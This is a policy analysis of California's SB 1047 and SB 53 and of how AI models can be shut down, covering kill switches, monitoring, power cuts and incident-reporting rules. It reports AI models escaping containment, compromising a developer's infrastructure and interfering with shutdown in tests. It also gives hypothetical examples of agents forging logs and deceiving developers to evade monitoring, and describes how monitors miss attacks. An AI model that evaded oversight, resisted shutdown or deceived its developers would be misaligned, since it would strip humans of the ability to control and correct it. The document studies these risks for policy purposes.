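OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 without mentioning the shutdown requirement. It argued that federal agencies had the knowledge and resources to manage an AI crisis, and that states would spread scarce expertise more thinly if they competed for it. According to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision of the bill.

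OpenAI's point about expertise was reasonable, especially for weapons risks, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified. But Congress had not passed an equivalent law. Gandhi noted that Congress could override a state law whenever it passed its own.

### The veto message

A California governor can strike individual spending items from a bill but otherwise has to accept or reject it whole. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 therefore blocked the shutdown requirement along with the rest of the bill, whatever he thought of that requirement.

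Newsom mainly objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

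Newsom wanted rules that could keep up with the technology and were based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing. He also worried about holding back innovation in California, which he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

These complaints are in tension, since one is that the bill covered too few models and another is that it covered too many uses. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a critical commentary on the veto message, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the bill's safeguards mostly consisted of having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

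Newsom's veto message did not mention the shutdown requirement, open models or incident reporting. The reasons he gave would not have been good arguments against the shutdown requirement. If small models can be dangerous, that is a reason to require more developers to be able to shut their models down. A developer also needs the same ability to stop a model whether people use it for party invitations or medical advice, although deciding to stop it is harder in the second case. The requirement may still have influenced him privately, given how much opponents had attacked it.

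He also rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in AI risks that affect national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" as long as it was based on evidence.

The bill's sponsors were less willing to wait for that evidence. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats from AI might appear quickly.

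### The June 2025 expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom proposed a group of researchers to work out guardrails for future legislation. Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

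Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. The group recommended that developers disclose more about how they test and secure their models, that independent experts assess the risks, and that the law protect employees who report dangers. It also recommended a system for reporting adverse events, meaning cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It did not recommend a shutdown mechanism, either for developers or for the state.

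Regulators have long collected such reports about aircraft and medicines. One patient who faints after taking a new drug may have skipped breakfast, but 50 similar reports suggest a problem with the drug. The group proposed making reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, starting with a fairly narrow set of harms.

This approach followed from Newsom's demand for evidence. If officials know too little about frontier models to write detailed safety rules, they can start by requiring developers to disclose more. That information is useful whether the risks are large or small. A shutdown requirement does little to inform officials, and its value depends on an emergency that many of the bill's critics considered hypothetical.

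But in a reporting system designed to reveal patterns over months, an analyst looking for a common fault across many incidents can wait two weeks for the next report, which would be too long for someone trying to stop an attack.

The report shaped SB 53 partly because Wiener needed Newsom's signature and Newsom had asked for its recommendations. SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. Wiener added its main transparency and incident-reporting requirements in July, a few weeks after the report came out. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Wiener's office, presented SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations.

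It also helped that critics of SB 1047 had already accepted much of what went into SB 53. Lofgren and Eshoo had supported the earlier bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, and had welcomed a late amendment requiring more public reporting. SB 1047's duty to report safety incidents had drawn far less criticism than its shutdown requirement. Wiener kept a version of the reporting duty in SB 53 and dropped the shutdown requirement.

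## What shutting down an AI model involves in practice

SB 1047 would have left developers to work out how to stop their models. A running model needs user accounts, software, servers, a network and electricity, so developers could have stopped at least some of what it does by removing any of these.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these as different levels at which someone can intervene. Each level has an owner, whoever has the technical means to carry out a shutdown there, who may not be the developer. Owners can act narrowly or broadly. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions stop more unrelated work.

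A developer with a dangerous model would usually want to start by stopping user accounts and running agents, which it can do without disrupting much else. It could then withdraw the model from service, halt its training, shut down a whole computing cluster or, as a last resort, have the power cut. The software steps should take seconds or minutes once someone has decided to act and knows where the model is running. Cutting the power against a data center operator's wishes would probably take much longer.

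### User accounts and running agents

People and companies use a closed model through accounts, which the developer's software checks on every request. Once staff disable an account, its next request fails, without affecting other customers. Feldgoise and colleagues include such restrictions among the ways to stop a malicious user of a commercial model, along with blocking the user's internet address. But that user may be able to open another account under a false name, and any malicious software the model has already written for them will keep working.

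Account restrictions can also affect far more people than intended. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in practice shut down both models worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

An agent consists of a model and a surrounding program that turns the model's output into actions, such as running commands or sending emails. To stop an agent, its operator ends that program and cancels the passwords and other credentials the agent uses to access outside systems. If a customer runs the program on its own servers, the developer cannot end it but can refuse its requests to the model. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes a product from Salesforce's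 MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the agent's credentials.

Other users of the model don't notice when an agent stops. However, programs the agent started on other machines may keep running, and no one can cancel a password without knowing that the agent has it.

People can be much slower than the software. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff have to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a dangerous agent might continue for up to half an hour after the alert. OpenAI wants to automate shutdowns for severe problems, but it told House Democrats in September 2026 that it was still building this capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is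 building automated shutdown capability*).

The half hour also starts only if the monitor detects something. In work connected with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its own monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the system missed half of the attacks in all ten tries and caught only eight attacks every time.

### The served model

To withdraw a model from service, its developer stops sending it requests and then ends the programs that hold its weights in the chips' memory. This should take minutes on machines the developer manages, since developers routinely replace one version of a model with another. If cloud companies also offer the model on their platforms, the developer needs them to do the same.

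Once a model is shut down, every product built on it stops working or has to switch to another model. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, warns that AI is quickly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the safeguards. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organizations to plan for a shutdown. A developer could reduce the disruption by sending customers' requests to an older model, but a hospital that has tested its software with one model cannot be sure it will work with another.

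Withdrawing a model from the public does not necessarily stop the copies that the developer's own staff use, which may run on separate machines. The main model behind the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in was a research model that only OpenAI used, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so switching off ChatGPT would not have stopped it.

### Training jobs and the computing cluster

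A large training run is a single job spread across thousands of chips. Software called a scheduler assigns chips to jobs, and the developer's engineers can use it to cancel a job. The chips stop work on that job within minutes, while other training jobs and the models serving customers continue. Developers regularly save the model's weights during training, so cancelling a job usually destroys only the work done since the last save. The saved weights remain in storage.

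If engineers cannot tell which jobs are involved, they may have to stop the whole cluster. The developer can do this on its own machines, and the cloud company can do it on machines it rents out. Everything else on the cluster stops too, possibly including the tools staff need to investigate what happened.

OpenAI once lost its services this way by accident. On 11 December 2024, engineers introduced a new tool for collecting data about its systems, and the tool overwhelmed the software that manages OpenAI's clusters. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) records that all of the company's services, from chatbots to video generation, were badly degraded or unavailable for more than four hours.

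Breaking the management software does not reliably stop a model, however, because programs already running on a machine can often continue without it. Engineers then lose their usual way to end those programs. An AI model might also interfere with this software. In the July incident, OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure, so a developer cannot assume that its controls will work when needed.

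The alternative is to disconnect the machines from the network. The model may keep running, but it can no longer reach outside systems. At a single site this is easy. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that "you literally unplug a cable". Outsiders would find this harder without the site's cooperation, because a large data center may connect through several network companies, and the model can still reach outside systems through any connection they miss.

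### Electrical power

A data center's operator can cut power to a rack of servers or to the whole building, and turn off the backup generators. A utility can only cut the supply from the grid, and engineers design data centers to keep running when that happens. According to Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, electrical storage inside the newest servers responds within milliseconds and battery systems take over in under a second. Generators can then supply the building until their fuel runs out.

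*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its power. It places this last of six escalating responses, after monitoring, voluntary disconnection, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data center's operator and compelled disconnection from the network. Cutting power is the least precise and most costly of the six.

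They imagine a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware rather than a threat to civilization, which might lead officials to disregard legal obstacles. In their scenario, a medium-sized firm licenses the weights of a closed frontier model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in leased data center space. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

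The developer of the original model cannot stop this agent, because the license gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned version or the machines it runs on. SB 1047 would not have changed that, because its shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controls.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, the agent could be hard to physically locate, the site could have backup power, or it could be unclear which laws apply and which institutions could act. An agent might also use computers outside US jurisdiction.

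Data centers in Northern Virginia, which has an unusually dense cluster of them, have kept running after losing their grid connection in two recent events. In the summer of 2024, 60 data centers there disconnected from the grid at once and switched to their own generators after protective equipment reacted to a change in voltage, according to C3 News Mag's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators*. A year later, data centers ran on backup power for several days after a fire at a substation in Loudoun County, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

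During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Some sites do not depend on a utility. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that rely mainly on power generated on site, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. A small off-grid data center in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours. To stop such a site by cutting its energy supply, officials would have to cut off the gas and the diesel separately.

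A power cut also stops everything else in the building, including the systems of tenants with no connection to the dangerous model. Cutting off many sites at once could endanger the grid. When the 60 Virginia data centers disconnected in 2024, the sudden drop in demand left grid operators with a large surplus of electricity.

The white paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power. If private companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) notes that an agent might copy itself elsewhere before officials obtained and carried out a court order.

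This conclusion rests mainly on an analysis of legal authority, supported by the evidence on backup power. It is convincing when the operator refuses to cooperate or cannot be reached, but a willing operator could switch off its own building much faster. Colgan and colleagues also acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A power cut would therefore be most useful against an agent that nobody can stop through software but cannot easily move.

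### Copies the developer cannot reach

A developer cannot directly shut down a stolen copy of its model, or one that has escaped onto someone else's servers, just as it cannot shut down copies of openly released weights. It may not know that the stolen or escaped copy exists.

Someone else may still be able to stop the copy. A cloud company can end a customer's programs, a network provider can cut the connection, and the police may be able to seize the machines. All of them need to know where the copy is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes a similar point about AI hardware, which authorities have to locate before they can inspect it or shut it down.

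A finished model is harder to find than a training run because it could be running in many more places, most of them smaller and less conspicuous. Stopping one stolen copy does not show that there are no others, because the thieves may have shared the files.

Feldgoise and colleagues think that stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may take several broad interventions and more coordination. Whoever orders the shutdown has to find out where the incident is coming from and which action would end it with the least disruption. They also need to know who can take that action and how to reach them. If the agent is running at three hosting companies, someone has to find the right person at each, possibly in the middle of the night, and persuade them that the request is genuine.

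Vermeer told Hall that stopping an AI system globally would be "an almost impossible thing to do", but he thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. That seems reasonable for agents on known machines, provided they are caught before they spread.

### What a drill would have to show

A written shutdown plan is weak evidence that a company can stop its model. The plan describes the company's systems as staff understood them at the time, and those systems change constantly. The company may since have rented a new data center, given an agent new credentials or moved its shutdown tool behind a login system that the model can disrupt. The risk containment protocols that GovOps proposed in November 2026 would have the same weakness if nobody tested them.

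A kill switch can fail. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's internal research models escaped from a restricted training environment and the company's kill switch did not work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training.

A useful drill would measure the time from the first alert to the end of the last running copy, including the time people spend deciding. It would also need a way to confirm, independently of the shutdown tool, that every copy had stopped. For example, engineers could look for chips still drawing a lot of power or for unexplained network traffic. A separate team could secretly start a few harmless copies in unusual places to test whether staff can find copies they do not know about.

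The drill should sometimes happen without warning, outside office hours, and with the usual management software unavailable. It should include the cloud companies that host the model, since the developer may depend on them. It also has to show how a shutdown affects customers. If a hospital's backup arrangements fail during a planned ten-minute pause, its staff can fix them before a real emergency.

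*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties. This would probably reveal many hidden dependencies among customers. It would reveal less about whether a developer could find an escaped agent, since everyone would know in advance which services had to stop. A company could learn a good deal from smaller drills at one data center, with less disruption.

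In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a successful drill with a cooperative model does not prove that the same method would work on one that resists. Outside testers can help by attacking the controls. The AI research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, Axios reported. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

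Refineries and chemical plants have had emergency shutdown systems for decades. These systems typically have their own sensors and a controller separate from the one that runs the plant. If the pressure in a tank passes a set limit, the controller automatically closes the relevant valves. Engineers often choose valves that also close when they lose power or their control signal. They test these parts regularly, because a valve that has stayed open for years may be stuck.

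AI developers have a harder problem than chemical plant operators. Nobody can measure when an agent has become dangerous as clearly as engineers can estimate roughly what pressure will burst a tank. A model can also run in several data centers at once and may be able to copy itself to others, while a chemical plant stays in one place.

Developers could still borrow the idea of making shutdown the default. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data center chips could require a signal every minute to keep working. Cutting the signal would stop them, much as losing a control signal closes a valve. The system sending the signal would need excellent protection, since a fault in it or an attack on it could stop every chip that depended on it.

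OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies the same idea to people by requiring staff to pause an agent unless they can show that the alarm is false. Without such a rule, they may be slow to act. Vermeer thinks companies have poor incentives to use even an easily built kill switch, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and helps their competitors. A refinery's owner also loses money when production stops, which is one reason to have the valves close automatically.

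## What SB 53 requires: reporting critical safety incidents

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the authorities, but it doesn't require a shutdown capability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out the rules in sections 22757.11 to 22757.16 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, whatever its revenue.

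How much the state learns depends mostly on the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The law lists four kinds, with conditions that exclude many events most people would call serious. Two of the four also depend on how the law defines catastrophic risk.

### Catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses of more than $1 billion. It also has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

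- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Property can be intangible, which presumably includes data, but a fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information available elsewhere in much the same form. Harm caused by a model in combination with other software counts only if the model materially contributed to it.

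Legislators wanted to cover the dangers AI adds to those already posed by older tools such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, explains that all three items on the list used to require expert knowledge.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a critique by the legal research group LawAI, finds the definition too narrow in two ways. If a model contributed to hundreds of deaths at different times and through separate channels, the deaths might not count as arising from a "single incident". The definition also excludes the risk of a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large the attack.

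### The four kinds of incident

The law defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

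SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to injury or death, however dangerous the model is. For example, the developer would have to report the theft if hackers used the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers and a patient died as a result. SB 1047 would probably have required a report even if nobody was hurt. The injury condition is also hard to apply, because a developer may know within hours that someone has copied its weights but never learn what the thieves did with them.

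An unsupervised agent attacking several banks and destroying records and equipment worth $1.2 billion is a clear example of harm from a catastrophic risk. The harm probably does not qualify if a criminal gang directs the model through the same attack, because people are overseeing the model.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether developers must report smaller disasters. A poison made with a model's expert help might kill three people when it could easily have killed hundreds. The natural reading is that the harm itself has to pass the threshold, so the developer would not have to report those deaths. But someone could argue that the deaths count because they resulted from a catastrophic risk. Courts must interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes, which slightly strengthens this argument.

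SB 53 does not define loss of control. In ordinary usage, the term means that a model is acting outside the limits set by the people responsible for it and they cannot promptly stop it. If such a model changes the settings at a chemical plant and one worker gets burned, the developer has to report it, because any bodily injury is enough. If the model instead spends two weeks in dozens of companies' networks and destroys $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone, the developer does not have to report the loss of control. If the damage passed $1 billion, the same event would qualify as harm from a catastrophic risk.

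LawAI points out that deception is the only kind of incident that does not require actual harm. Suppose a model that is good at hacking is doing ordinary programming work for its developer, and it forges its activity logs to hide that it is giving itself access to outside networks. The developer would probably have to report this, but not if the model forged the logs in a test where researchers deliberately gave it the opportunity and a reason to do so.

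The exception for tests makes sense, since researchers run many of them and having to report every deception would discourage testing. But it covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If a model unexpectedly deceived its monitors during a test of its hacking skills, the exception would seem not to apply.

The other conditions on deception still apply. The model has to deceive its developer, so lying to a customer does not count. The episode also has to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which leaves a lot of room for judgment. The developer makes that judgment first, and if it decides an episode does not qualify, officials may never hear about it.

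### The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. A reasonable belief that an incident had occurred would have been enough to start SB 1047's 72-hour deadline, but SB 53 refers only to "discovering" one. A developer might therefore argue that it had not discovered an incident until it finished investigating whether, for example, a theft of its weights had led to an injury.

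If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Depending on the incident, that could be a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, and it need not be Cal OES. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought law enforcement might be better equipped than Cal OES to respond quickly. SB 53 does not require the authority to tell Cal OES, but the committee understood that the developer would still have to report to Cal OES within the usual 15 days.

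The 24-hour rule has a serious gap. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and every type except deception requires that harm has already occurred. Suppose a model has taken over the controls of a water treatment plant, and engineers expect unsafe water to reach homes within hours. If the model has not deceived its developer, SB 53 does not require the developer to tell anyone until somebody falls ill. LawAI reads the rule similarly.

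Even the committee's example of an urgent incident may not qualify. The committee wrote that a developer would have to notify law enforcement immediately if it detected that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. But if nobody has used the weapon yet, it has not harmed anyone, so it probably has not caused a critical safety incident. Most developers would surely call the authorities anyway, though SB 53 probably does not require it.

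The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, by contrast, argued that the 15-day deadline was too rigid because a developer might not know all the facts by then. This objection is fairly weak, since the law requires very little detail and lets developers amend their reports later. The rule on amendments may even be too loose. A developer "may" file an amended report but does not have to, so one that reports a single injury and later learns of 40 more has no clear duty to disclose them.

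### What a report contains, and who can file one

The law lists four items for an incident report:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

An official responding to an emergency would need information that the list does not include: which model was involved, where copies of it are running, whether the incident is still going on, who else is in danger, what the developer has done to stop the model, and whom to call at any hour. Cal OES also could not tell from these four items whether the report was on time, because they include the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it.

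Cal OES can presumably ask for more information on its form, and a developer can volunteer more. But a developer that provided only the four items would have a good argument that it had complied.

Members of the public can file reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

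A company that finds an AI agent in its network could file a report before the agent's developer knows anything is wrong, but it would struggle to explain why the break-in qualified as a critical safety incident. Unless someone had been hurt or the losses were enormous, whether it qualified might depend on whether the model had deceived its developer, which an outsider usually cannot see.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

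Developers make most of the disclosures SB 53 requires about particular models either when they release a model or after an incident. A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the time of release, and a large developer's report must summarize its assessments of the model's catastrophic risks. Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, but it need not discuss any particular unreleased model.

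The confidential summaries that large developers send Cal OES are therefore the law's only regular source of information about risks from unreleased models. They cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", including any assessment of the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells Cal OES in writing that it has chosen another reasonable schedule.

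The law does not say how long or detailed a summary should be, whether it has to name the models, or how often a developer has to assess the risks from internal use. The developer cannot stop assessing them, because its framework has to describe how it assesses and manages them, and it has to follow that framework. But if the framework provided for one assessment a year, there might be little to summarize in the other three quarters.

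An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish these assessments on their websites. Legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model is released.

The business groups called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might try to steal them. The concern about theft is reasonable, since knowing the weaknesses of several companies' unreleased models would be very useful to an attacker. SB 53 requires Cal OES to protect reports on internal use from unauthorized access and to show them only to staff with a specific need to know. This should help, though it also leaves fewer officials who might spot a problem.

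### Confidentiality and the annual report

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and other members of the public cannot use that law to obtain them. The Legislature exempted them because publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not include cities, counties, other states or the companies a model has attacked. The permission to share does not mention internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could show one to the governor's staff.

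From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The information must be anonymized and combined, which may be difficult with so few companies. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, though the true number was probably higher because companies often do not disclose how much computing power they use. Readers could still probably guess which company was behind any incident described in detail, so Cal OES may choose to say very little.

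### Penalties and equivalent federal rules

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same penalties apply if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

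A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it fails to report them. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. SB 53's enforcement section also does not mention injunctions, which SB 1047 would have expressly allowed.

The duty to follow the framework might matter more in an emergency than the duty to report. A framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer wrote that it would shut a model down within an hour of losing control, it would have to do so or risk a penalty. But it could also write something much vaguer. And as with the protocols under SB 1047, the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

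Developers may eventually be able to comply with the incident-reporting rules by following federal ones instead. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that wants to use this option has to declare that it intends to follow the federal standard. If it then fails to meet that standard, it violates SB 53, even if the standard comes from otherwise voluntary guidance.

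The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection hoped this might help lead to a national reporting system. But the federal rule would not have to require reports to California, so Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports from any company that chose this option. It should still receive their internal-use summaries, because a different section of the law requires those.

### How the incident rules changed in 2025

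Legislators changed SB 53's incident rules twice between early July 2025 and the bill's passage in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, contains both the original rules and the first changes. Legislators made the second changes on 5 September, a week before the Assembly's final vote.

| | 8 July draft | Committee amendments, 16 July | Enacted text |
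| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Deadline for imminent danger | None | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Unauthorized access to weights | Always an incident | Always an incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
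| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | If it causes death, injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception outside a test for it | Always an incident, if meant to subvert controls or monitoring | The same | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model reaches a danger threshold for the first time | Not an incident | An incident | Not an incident |
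| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

The July amendments mostly made the bill stricter. The committee noted that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision, gave developers only 72 hours to report. It asked whether an effective response required faster reporting, and whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an imminent threat. It addressed both concerns with the 24-hour rule. The committee's wording would have required disclosure "as soon as practicable" and within 24 hours at most, but the enacted text includes only the 24-hour limit.

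Cal OES replaced the Attorney General in September. The committee's doubts about the Attorney General may have contributed, and Cal OES already housed the state's cybersecurity center. Cost may also have been a factor. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. The department said it could not do the work without extra funding. But the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, estimated that Cal OES's costs could also reach the low millions of dollars a year.

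The most important September change limited reportable incidents involving stolen weights or loss of control to those in which someone had been hurt. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill was narrowed in response to opponents' concerns. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had asked legislators to remove "vague triggers" and complained that developers could not report on incidents in systems they did not control.

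The July definition did need some narrowing. Read literally, it would have counted an employee opening a folder of weights without permission as an incident. But injury is a poor test of whether a theft is serious, because stealing a dangerous model's weights is serious before anyone gets hurt. Legislators could have used SB 1047's test of whether the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. They adopted a similar test for deception, but not for stolen weights or loss of control.

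*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener's press release of 9 July, listed model-enabled weapons threats, major cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of reportable incidents. Under the enacted text, none of these would be reportable without an injury, more than $1 billion in damage, or a model that deceived its developer.

The September amendments also removed the only reporting trigger designed to warn the state before anything had gone wrong. The July amendments would have required a developer to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Cal OES may still learn that a model has reached a threshold from an internal-use summary, but possibly months later.

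Another July amendment would have required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they owned and controlled. The committee stressed that the amendment would not have required them to have that ability. The enacted law omits this disclosure requirement.

The enacted law lowered the maximum fine to $1 million but removed two protections for developers. The July amendments had limited the fine for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody to $10,000, and had given developers 30 days to correct a first one. The enacted law has a single limit for all violations and no grace period. The trade groups complained that a company might have to pay $1 million for a paperwork error, though a court would have to consider how minor the error was.

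Anthropic supported the bill after the September amendments. It wrote that the requirements would formalize what it and many other developers already did and make it harder for companies to cut back on safety disclosures in order to compete. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

Part of the broader July definition survives in SB 53's whistleblower rules, which are in the state's Labor Code. Under those rules, unauthorized access to weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes property damage, even if nobody is hurt. This definition only helps determine which employees count as responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, and doesn't add to what companies have to report.

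Those employees can tell the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk before any incident occurs, and SB 53 prohibits their employer from retaliating. The company itself has no duty to report such a danger to Cal OES as an incident. LawAI objects that this leaves individual employees to warn the state, and that the state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliating against one of them.

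## What the Office of Emergency Services can do with a report

Once a developer reports a critical safety incident, Cal OES has to work out what happened and who else needs to know. SB 53 gives the office little guidance on how to do this and few powers to find out more.

### The reporting channel

Reports go through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), which state law requires Cal OES to lead, according to a California Legislature analysis of AB 979. That 2025 bill called for the center to write a playbook for sharing information about AI threats. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August 2026, describes Cal-CSIC as the state's central hub for cybersecurity. The center shares information about threats with other governments, universities and private companies,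 and coordinates the response to attacks.

Cal OES accepts AI reports through a secure online portal, reached by a link or QR code on the center's web page. Developers and members of the public use the same portal, and large developers also use it to send their summaries of risks from internal use. The web page mostly repeats SB 53's purposes and wording. It does not explain whether the filer will get a reply, how soon someone will read the report, or whether anyone checks the portal overnight.

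A cybersecurity center is better suited to some AI incidents than others. Its staff should quickly understand a report that an AI agent has broken into a water company's network, but they would need help from public health officials if a model had given someone expert advice on making a pathogen. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass reports to other state agencies, so it can get that help, but someone at the center first has to recognize that the report is urgent.

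### Staff, money and reports received

Cal OES does not seem to have published how many people review AI reports, what training they have or what it has spent on the work, though legislative staff estimated the cost in 2025. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* include one on Cal-CSIC's spending, but it covers the 2023–24 fiscal year, before SB 53 existed.

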